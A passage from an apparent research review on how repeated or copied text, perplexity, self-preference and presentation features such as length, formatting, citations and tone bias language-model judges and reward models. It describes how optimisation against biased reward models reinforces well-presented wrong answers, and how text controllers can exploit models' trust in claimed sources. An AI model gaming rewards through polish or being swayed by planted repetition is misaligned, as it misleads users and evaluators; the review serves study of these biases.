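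Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, with contrasting results. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, repeating one user's table was enough to shift its choice. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, which used a compressed version of the model, three copies from one outlet did not raise its acceptance, which rose only when the outlet names differed. The finding that repeated text matters more than the number of sources therefore applies to a forced choice between two conflicting tables, but not to every judgment a model makes. Phi4 responded to both the extra copies and the extra outlets.

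The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no knowledge to distinguish the two, so copies of a report could only make them more likely to answer "true". The effect was smaller for claims that contradicted their stored knowledge. Phi4 accepted 7% of these false claims without any report and 24% after three copies. *Task Matters* (2026) similarly found that restating information makes models rely more on the prompt, which harms performance on tasks that require stored knowledge.

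Copies are common in real news. Metales and colleagues searched a sample of 200,000 English articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. In a labelled subset, most of these links came from news agency stories, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content. A search that returns five articles may therefore return fewer than five independent reports.

### Newer models that know which reports are copies

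Shao and colleagues tested whether models can weigh dependent reports correctly when the prompt describes the dependence. Each prompt contained six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. It gave information on how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly their errors were related. The model had to give the probability that the answer was "yes", which Shao and colleagues compared with the exact value.

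Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. When three agreeing reports carried as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones, both models weighted them at 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three exact copies as 2.91 reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna mostly gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability.

Opus and Sol reasoned before answering and Haiku and Luna did not, so the study cannot separate the benefit of reasoning from that of a more capable model. The task was also a probability calculation with every number supplied, so it shows that leading models can discount copies but does not test whether they notice copies among ordinary web pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from other experiments that most models are somewhat sensitive to dependence between sources.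 It also warns that models give extra weight to a claimed source even when nothing in the text confirms it, which anyone who controls the text can exploit.

### Telling a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried instructing the models to identify the sources for each answer and assess their credibility, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back toward the government's claim, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception.

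Instructions can also make a model reject too much. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three copies came from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 76% to zero. It was treating the note as a warning rather than counting the copies as one report, which would have left acceptance near 64%, its rate after a single report without a note. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note. The same note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4.

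Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. This rule is correct for exact copies, and it made Haiku's answers about copies more accurate. But when reports from the same source had independent errors, following it meant discarding useful evidence. Opus and Sol followed it almost perfectly, and their answers went from nearly exact to about 21 percentage points off the correct probability (root-mean-square error). Luna's answers to the same questions became somewhat more accurate, even though it had tended to give the reports too little weight. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how the model weighs reports without it and on how close the reports are to being copies.

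### Training toward the answer without repetition

Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without repetition. They used two versions of the model. The teacher was the original, which stayed fixed. The student started as an identical copy, and training adjusted a small set of added weights. Each training example had a prompt *U*, in which both tables appeared once, and a prompt *R*, in which one of them appeared twice. The student's penalty was:

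L = λ · KL(teacher on *U* ‖ student on *U*) + (1 − λ) · KL(teacher on *U* ‖ student on *R*)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives the two answers probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the student gives *q*₁ and *q*₂, then:

KL = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂)

The part weighted by λ keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The part weighted by 1 − λ penalizes the student if repetition changes its answer. Schuster and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which puts most of the weight on resisting repetition. (An appendix gives 200, which must be a mistake, since it would reward the student for being swayed.)

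Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 60% and the user's answer 40%. The student gives the same probabilities on *U*, but repeating the user's table shifts them to 30% and 70% on *R*. The divergence is 0 on *U* and 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.7) = 0.19 on *R*, so the penalty is 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.15. Training lowers the penalty by moving the student's probabilities on *R* back toward 60% and 40%.

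The training data contained 1,500 conflicts in which the sources were newspapers and named people. The test used different entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. Schuster and colleagues combined the fine-tuning with a prompt to consider credibility and averaged the results over seven training runs.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
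|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

After training, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% when the competing claim had no source and by 78.3% when it came from social media. The training carried over to kinds of sources that the student model had not seen, so the model learned more than which newspapers to trust. However, the training also weakened the preference for government claims over unsourced ones by about a quarter. The evidence comes from one small model that chose between tables without reasoning first.

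The method also uses the original model's answer as its target, whether or not that answer is sensible. Using this target is appropriate when the repeats are exact copies from the same source, because they add no evidence. But if the repeated table came from a second, independent source, the same penalty would teach the student to ignore real confirmation.

Removing copies before they reach the model avoids retraining. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed judges only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that the judges accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The detector, which compared wording, found 92% of lightly edited copies but none of those that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which flagged reports that added few new names or figures,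 found 81% to 91% of the reworded copies. It flagged only 17% of real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists usually add details of their own.

### Repeating a claim without end

Two copies of a claim can reverse a model's choice, but Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that, under certain assumptions, the effect of repetition has a limit. Their prompts contained a question, a sentence asserting an answer and a cue to respond. One question asked how many months a US senator had served, and the repeated sentence was "'Five' is true."

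The proof follows the prompt through the transformer's layers. In each layer, attention heads combine information from earlier tokens. If *v*ₜ is the information at token *t* and *s*ₜ is a score for its relevance, a head's output is:

output = Σ exp(*s*ₜ) *v*ₜ / Σ exp(*s*ₜ)

An attention head's output is a weighted average. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between two tokens through a fixed set of waves. The score for a repeated word therefore rises and falls with distance but stays within bounds. As copies are added, the average of these waves approaches a constant, as the average height of a sine wave does over many cycles, so the head's output settles too.

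In the next layer, the later copies of the sentence have nearly identical internal states, so the same argument applies. Hu and colleagues extend it to every layer and conclude that the model's final state and its next-token probabilities approach limits.

Under the softmax function, the gap between the model's raw scores for the repeated answer and its original answer equals the logarithm of the odds between the two. With enough repetition, the model will switch to the repeated answer if this gap settles above zero, but no amount of repetition will make the switch last if the gap settles below zero.

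The gap is in log odds, so it is directly comparable to the cousin example. Each additional independent witness who is right 70% of the time adds 0.85 to the log odds, and the total has no upper limit, so enough witnesses can outweigh any registry. Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated claims do not accumulate like evidence. But even a limited effect can still be an error, since a copy of a claim should add nothing.

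The proof assumes that the model has an infinite context window, that its internal states stay bounded, that rotary embeddings are its only source of information about position, and that its other operations are sufficiently smooth. Real models have finite context windows, and the theorem does not show how many repetitions are needed to get close to the limit.

Hu and colleagues describe the limit as dependent on the question, but their proof suggests that it depends only on the repeated sentence and the answer cue. The question has a fixed number of tokens, so its share of the weighted average shrinks to zero in every layer as the sentence repeats. The question would then affect the limit only because different questions come with different repeated sentences. A model that keeps its answer after 1,000 repetitions may do so because the question still has some influence, which it would lose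 in the limit.

The experiments used six models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and up to 1,000 repetitions. The main question sets were OpenBookQA, Mintaka and SimpleQA, with 2,330 questions in total. After 1,000 repetitions, at least 87% of the layers in every model had settled by the loosest of three criteria, and 34% to 95% had settled by the strictest, depending on the model.

Hu and colleagues also used their estimate of the limit to predict whether each answer would change. At 1,000 repetitions, the predictions' average accuracy was 86% for changes from one wrong answer to another, 80% for changes from right to wrong and 82% for changes from wrong to right. The estimate uses internal states from a prompt that already contains the repetitions, so these predictions can't be made from the question alone.

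The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most answers seem to have changed. Hu and colleagues also report F1 scores, which ignore correct predictions that an answer would stay the same. If F1 counts a change as the positive outcome, as is usual, the accuracy and F1 scores for changes from right to wrong imply that those predictions made up only about 1% to 6% of cases in five of the six models. Always predicting a change would have been nearly as accurate there. The experiments are stronger evidence that the effect of repetition levels off than that many answers can resist it.

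Hassan and Barber found that human truth ratings also level off, with little further gain after nine showings. However, their curve averages over many people and statements, whereas the theorem concerns a single prompt. An effect that approaches a limit can also rise and fall along the way. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims after three copies but only 50% after ten. Some of its longer answers were cut off before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raised the ten-copy figure only to 61%.

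## Language model judges and familiar or well-presented text

Researchers suspect that language model judges have two biases that resemble a fluency effect. Judges may favour text to which they assign high probability, and they may favour text that looks good because of its length, neat formatting or references. Each bias needs separate evidence, because a judge does not necessarily assign a higher probability to a long answer with headings and citations than to a short, plain one.

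Most of the studies also measure preference, not belief. A judge that picks the longer of two correct answers has not accepted anything false. It misjudges truth only if it picks a wrong answer over a right one or accepts a claim it should have rejected.

### Self-preference and perplexity

The idea that judges favour likely text comes from research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. Some judges do this even when the prompt does not say who wrote which answer. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) proposes that the cause is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own writing is predictable to it, and it may favour predictable text whoever wrote it.

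They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. Eight of those models served as judges, each seeing every pair in both orders. The measure of self-preference compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

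GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a self-preference score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also showed clear self-preference, while three models slightly undervalued their own answers.

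To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and recorded how often judges and people chose each one. Most judges favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of the six with available perplexities did so more strongly than people. For most of them, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did.

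However, the perplexities of GPT-4's answers were not available, so the explanation remains untested on the judge with the largest bias. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, shows that a preference for predictable text does not always produce self-preference. Its own answers were more predictable to it, and perplexity affected its judgments more than it affected people's, yet it slightly undervalued its own answers.

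### Better text may also be likelier text

Developers train language models to predict well-written text and, later, the kinds of answers that people like. Good answers therefore tend to have low perplexity, so a judge that chose only on quality would still choose low-perplexity answers more often. Comparing the judge's choices with people's helps separate a preference for low perplexity from a preference for quality, but only as far as people's choices reflect quality. A judge that detects errors better than people do might also choose low-perplexity answers more often than they do.

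Mistakes in the human labels can also inflate the measure of self-preference. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 95% of pairs, people label 10% of pairs wrongly, and the judge always picks the better answer. The judge then agrees with people in 99% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 32% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer, because most of those labels are mistakes. The difference between these rates gives the judge a self-preference score of 0.67, although it has no bias. In the actual data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so the score of 0.52 could partly reflect how good GPT-4's answers were.

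Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to test whether a judge favours its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference matched objectively better performance. Some harmful self-preference remained, particularly on tasks where the judge's own answer was wrong. Judges may be poor at comparing answers to questions they cannot solve, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by comparing each judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference.

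Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied a related bias, in which judges favor answers from their own model family. Judges from four families compared answers to 194 prompts, and no judge rated its own text. The table shows the support each family's answers received, where 50% would mean winning half of the comparisons.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges |
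|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing different judges on the same family's answers, which removes the difference in quality. Every family did better with its own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, and the gain was equal for Qwen and Yi. Comparing how each judge treats its own family with how it treats the others makes the Qwen judge appear to favour Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge appear unbiased. That comparison mixes bias with answer quality, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's lowest.

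Answers from the judge's own model family were also more predictable to it, with an average probability per token of about 50%, compared with 25% for other answers. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of support by about 35% (0.299 in log odds). Adding the judge's likelihood for each answer as a control reduced this advantage to about 12% (0.116 in log odds, a 61% drop), which was still statistically significant.

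The analysis does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the family bias. Awuni and colleagues warn that something else could make the same text both easier to predict and more highly rated. For example, two models with similar training may favor the same kind of opening, and a judge could reward that opening without being influenced by its predictability. Coefficients can also change between regressions of this type for purely mathematical reasons. The likelihood measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

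Human ratings provide some evidence that quality is not the whole explanation. On 248 pairs with an agreed human verdict, adding that verdict to the regression raised the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. However, the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality. As Awuni and colleagues say, a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

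### Judgments at equal perplexity

Another approach is to look for a bias that remains when perplexity is the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour English answers because English is more predictable to them. The study used exam questions that professional translators had translated into 14 languages, and paired the correct answer to each question with a wrong one, with one answer in English and the other in another language. Although the judges were told to ignore language, most favoured the English answer when the question was in English.

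For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained on several languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge still favoured an English answer more when its competitor was in Chinese than when both were in English. Including language as a predictor improved predictions most for less widely used languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

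The weak correlation partly reflects how perplexity was measured. A correct answer can have high perplexity just because the model would have worded it differently. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style before calculating the perplexity of its core words. They acknowledge that errors in this process could make perplexity look less important, and language more important, than they are.

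Zhou and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to truth judgments than most preference studies, because one answer in each pair was wrong. A judge that favors English will sometimes choose a false English answer over a true one in Swahili. They detected this bias by comparing accuracy when the true answer was in English with accuracy when it was in the other language.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges for verdicts that a computer could check, such as whether a program passes a test or a text contains no commas. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. This is partly because strong models make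 subtler mistakes, but when Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

Perplexity could be calculated for nine open-weight judges. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 for programming (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. Perplexity thus does not seem to explain all the self-preference in programming. But a quarter of the outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable in it.

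On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Judges' scores may therefore depend on perceived authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found such an effect with text no judge had written. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from the same 200 sentences, then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, whichever model had chosen it.

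Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity, since each model had recognizable preferences and its own selections should have been familiar to it. The argument is weaker if familiarity means low perplexity, because even if a model tends to choose certain ideas, a shuffled list of them in someone else's words is not necessarily easier for it to predict. The experiment does show that a belief about authorship can change a score when the text stays the same.

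### Padding, references and tone

The first research on well-presented text examined answer length. In 2023, Saito and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo made more errors when the better answer was the shorter one than when it was the longer one, and found that the models favoured longer answers more than people did. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues reported that invented references and rich formatting influenced both human and language model judges.

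The same year, another group released CALM, a benchmark that covers 12 possible biases in language model judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo edit one answer in a pair, for example by padding it with redundant sentences, adding an invented citation or giving it an emotional tone, and counted how often the judge kept its original verdict. Even strong judges changed some verdicts.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of the CALM tests in October 2026 on two judges from 2024 or earlier and five current ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They corrected two weaknesses in the design. Judges sometimes change their verdict when they simply receive the same prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted these chance changes:

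excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change when the prompt is repeated

CALM had also padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding would still choose the better answer and so appear unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues padded each answer in turn and did the same with citations. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each edit changed the share of verdicts in favour of the edited answer.

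| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding on the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Emotional tone on the worse answer | +5 | 0 | −4 to −1 |
| Emotional tone on the better answer | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

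GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding and invented citations, as the early studies would suggest, but all five current judges penalized them. Padding the worse answer or changing its tone had little effect on the current judges. This doesn't show that they ignore such edits, because they rarely chose the worse answer even before the edit and could hardly choose it less often. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, but at most 6% of any current judge's.

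It is less clear whether these reactions are mistakes. One invented citation is to an interview in which Nelson Mandela explains that the last step in a young bird's development is leaving the nest, and a judge has good reason to distrust an answer that quotes it. One angry answer to an arithmetic problem begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many users would also consider that answer worse. Padding is a harder case because the prompt said to ignore length, but redundant sentences also make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues note that settling the question would require real citations and rewrites that keep clarity fixed.

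In the padding and tone tests, both answers were meant to reach the correct result, before and after the edit. A changed verdict therefore shows that the judge rated the answer lower, not that it judged the result to be false. Another test replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its result. The current judges switched to the other answer in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the nonsense was easy to spot, as in a solution to a problem about the price of a pen that involved unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale.

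The study also included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. In most tests, the edits changed 30% of the verdicts these models made with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Irrelevant features thus mattered most when the choice was close, much as repetition raises people's acceptance most for statements that seem neither clearly true nor clearly false. An emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, however, often changed confident verdicts too.

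On 19% to 24% of prompts, emotional tone, changes of order, claims about majority opinion and citations on the worse answer each shifted the median model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. These edits changed the verdict about as often, so a study that records only which answer wins can miss about half of the affected judgments.

The CALM tests do not include headings or bold type, so the rerun cannot show whether current judges still respond to rich formatting as judges did in 2024. Current judges penalize padding, but they could still favor rich formatting because it can make an answer clearer.

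### The same answer in another typeface

The human experiments on print contrast and typeface leave every word the same, unlike any of these edits. Researchers could run such an experiment on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, by showing it a picture of the statement. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a precedent among human graders, who give significantly lower marks for content when the handwriting is messy, even when instructed to judge only the substance.

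A literature search found no experiment that compared a vision-language judge's verdicts on the same answer shown in different typefaces or contrasts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images, describes direct tests of bias in such judges as limited. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports one such test, in which adding an ordinary plausible explanation to a fixed image, question and answer shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. But the explanation also gave the judges more text to read, so the test changed more than appearance.

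Studies of other tasks show that typeface can affect a vision-language model's accuracy. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), the choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and a font that imitates handwriting lowered it the most. The models could still read that font, getting only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong when they copied out the text in a separate test, and these errors did not predict which questions they answered incorrectly. Fonts common in training data did little harm. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), by contrast, found no clear difference in accuracy between font families, although its authors had expected cursive fonts to be harder to read.

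Colour seems to matter less, unless it draws attention to particular words. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested how far models follow written evidence that they receive as an image. Printing all the text in red or on a yellow background had little effect on their answers. Highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect, but unlike a general change in legibility, it also points the model to a particular answer.

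A model's ability to describe a typeface does not reliably indicate whether the typeface affects it. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) found that vision-language models read text almost perfectly but often cannot identify its font or size or whether it is bold.

An experiment on truth judgments could use the design by Vogel and colleagues, mixing true and false statements in strong and weak contrast in one prompt. The accuracy results for the handwriting font suggest that hard-to-read text might make a model worse at telling true statements from false ones, rather than produce the bias toward answering "false" that the fluency account predicts.

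## Length, formatting and tone in reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which raters have labelled the better one, and presentation can affect its score in three ways. Raters may favour a feature such as a confident tone, and the model then learns their error. Raters may judge only quality, but the better answers in the data may also tend to be longer and tidier. Or training may add an error by making the score depend on a feature more than the raters' choices did.

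Preference labels alone cannot always show why a reward model favors polished answers. Suppose raters choose the more polished of two equally correct answers 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, polish then adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points to an answer's reward. Now suppose other raters ignore polish and always choose the correct answer, which is the more polished one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that cannot check facts will also learn to give polish 0.85 points.

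### A wrong answer with enough polish

An invented example shows how small bonuses can add up. A reward model's score is the sum of points for correctness and for each presentation feature. Polish is worth 0.85 points. Raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 40% of the time, so the wrong answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.40 points lower. Correctness must therefore be worth 0.85 + 0.40 = 1.25 points. The table shows what happens if the wrong answer also has other features worth 0.85 points each, such as a list of references or a confident tone.

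| Features on the wrong answer | Lead over a plain right answer | Predicted share of raters choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.25 | 22% |
| One | −0.40 | 40% |
| Two | +0.45 | 61% |
| Three | +1.30 | 79% |

Most raters chose the right answer over a wrong answer that had only one feature. The 61% is a prediction about a comparison they may never have made. If two features would sway most raters, the reward model has learned the error from them. But people may become suspicious of an answer that is too polished, in which case the error comes from the model adding up the bonuses for each feature.

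Optimising against a reward model's score tends to find combinations of presentation features that raise the score. The features can accumulate one at a time, even if they never appeared together in the reward model's training data. When nearly all of a language model's answers to a question are wrong, only presentation separates their scores, so training reinforces the best-presented wrong answer. The habit also spreads to other questions, because headings and a confident tone suit almost any question, whereas a fact helps with only a few.

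The score still rewards accuracy: a right answer with two features gets 2.95 points, while a wrong answer with the same two gets 1.70. A language model that could polish every answer equally well would gain nothing by being wrong. The bonus does more harm when the model can't find the right answer, or when an honest answer has to be short or uncertain. If raters were more careful and chose the right answer over an equally polished wrong one 95% of the time instead of 78%, correctness would be worth 2.94 points, and a wrong answer would need four features to outscore a right answer with none.

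### Length in the labels and in the score

Human raters respond to presentation, including the rich formatting and invented references that Guiming Chen and colleagues tested. For length, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels in three datasets with the scores of reward models trained on those datasets. Human raters labelled the answers in WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions. The labels in Stack, a set of technical answers, came from users' upvotes. No one rated the conversations in RLCD, where a language model wrote the worse replies when told to be unhelpful.

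| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer has the better label | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing lengths in the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The WebGPT raters favoured longer answers only slightly, by the equivalent of 0.23 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's score correlated strongly with length. This suggests that the model had learned little else from the labels. It does not show that length added much to the score, because a score based on length alone would have a correlation of 1 even if each extra word added almost nothing. The model's accuracy fell almost to chance when Singhal and colleagues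 removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

RLCD used no raters, so raters' taste cannot explain the result. Helpful replies were longer on average, but balancing the lengths barely changed the correlation between length and reward. The reward model must therefore also have linked length to reward through other features of the replies, some of which may have been genuine signs of helpfulness.

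Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for each pair over several rounds of training. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the reward model scored one answer clearly higher, it was usually the longer answer, and this was also true of most pairs where the model scored the wrong answer much higher. The model seems to have learned the easy pattern of length before subtler ones. They reduced its reliance on length by adding easily constructed training pairs in which an answer to the question, even a poor one, ranked above an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

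Singhal and colleagues then trained language models using these scores as the reward. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When they compared scores before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers could not get much longer.

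Rewarding answers only for being close to a target length worked about as well as normal training. Language models preferred the resulting answers to the original model's answers in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after normal training. The judges may have favoured length too, but that does not fully explain these results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training.

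These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. For a newer comparison in *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. In each pair, people had chosen the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown formatting. Five reward models agreed with people's choices on 20% to 51% of the pairs, with an average of 33%.

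This looks like an error added by training, but it is hard to tell because the 1,000 pairs include only those in which people chose the shorter answer. Suppose that, for every pair of this kind, people choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would always score the longer answer higher, so its ranking would match people's choices in none of the 1,000 pairs. Separating error inherited from people's choices from error added by training would also require the pairs in which people chose the longer answer.

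### RM-Bench: wrong answers in a richer style

RM-Bench avoids this problem by using answers known to be right or wrong. Liu and colleagues used 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers from GPT-4o and used software tests or known solutions to find one right answer and one wrong one. In the safety pairs, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

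"RM-Bench: Benchmarking Reward Models of Language Models with Subtlety and Style" (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the best overall average scored the correct answer higher in 89.0% of easy pairs, where the correct answer has the richer style, and in 46.6% of hard pairs, where the incorrect answer does. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

More recent results show the same gap. Shinoda and colleagues report that the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 92.8% on easy pairs and 52.4% on hard pairs. The five smaller models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 26% accuracy on hard pairs in chat, 32% in code, 41% in mathematics and 85% in safety. Safety is probably easier because a refusal differs from harmful instructions in far more than one fact.

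Liu, Miao and colleagues give an overall average of 52.5% for these five models, which seems better than the best model of 2024. But they count every pair equally, and a third of the prompts concern safety. The 2024 figures weight the four subjects equally, which would bring the new average down to 46.0%. (These models have between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.)

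A reward model free of style bias should do about equally well on easy and hard pairs if the styles do not differ in useful content, so high accuracy on hard pairs is not good in itself. SOLAR-10.7B, a language model that Liu and colleagues also used to score answers, reached 69.4% on hard pairs but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it penalised the richer style. As noted earlier, though, the longer wrong answers may contain extra information that deserves some credit.

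Liu and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's RM-Bench score predicts how well language models trained with it perform. Across several tasks in mathematics, code and safety, reward models with higher scores tended to produce better language models, with a correlation of 0.55 (*p* = 0.07). They trained with only four reward models, so this is weak evidence.

### JudgeBiasBench: moving one feature at a time

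RM-Bench covers length and Markdown. Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced JudgeBiasBench in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). It covers 12 kinds of bias, nine of which apply to reward models. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For features such as tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. For gender and race, it added a statement of identity to the better answer only. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the new versions, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which it still chose the answer people had preferred.

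They separate bias from a plain lack of ability. A reward model that gives a high score to the claim that the square root of 36 is 7 may simply be bad at arithmetic. Their measure therefore covers only the pairs that a model ranked correctly before the rewrite:

bias sensitivity = pairs ranked correctly before but wrongly after / pairs ranked correctly before

The table gives this measure for four features. The last two columns show accuracy over all nine. The figures after the rewrite were calculated from the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

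| Reward model | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | References | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 79.8% | 70.8% |
| RB2, Llama 3.1 8B Base | 31.8% | 38.4% | 20.6% | 11.7% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
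| RB2, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 83.1% | 68.9% |
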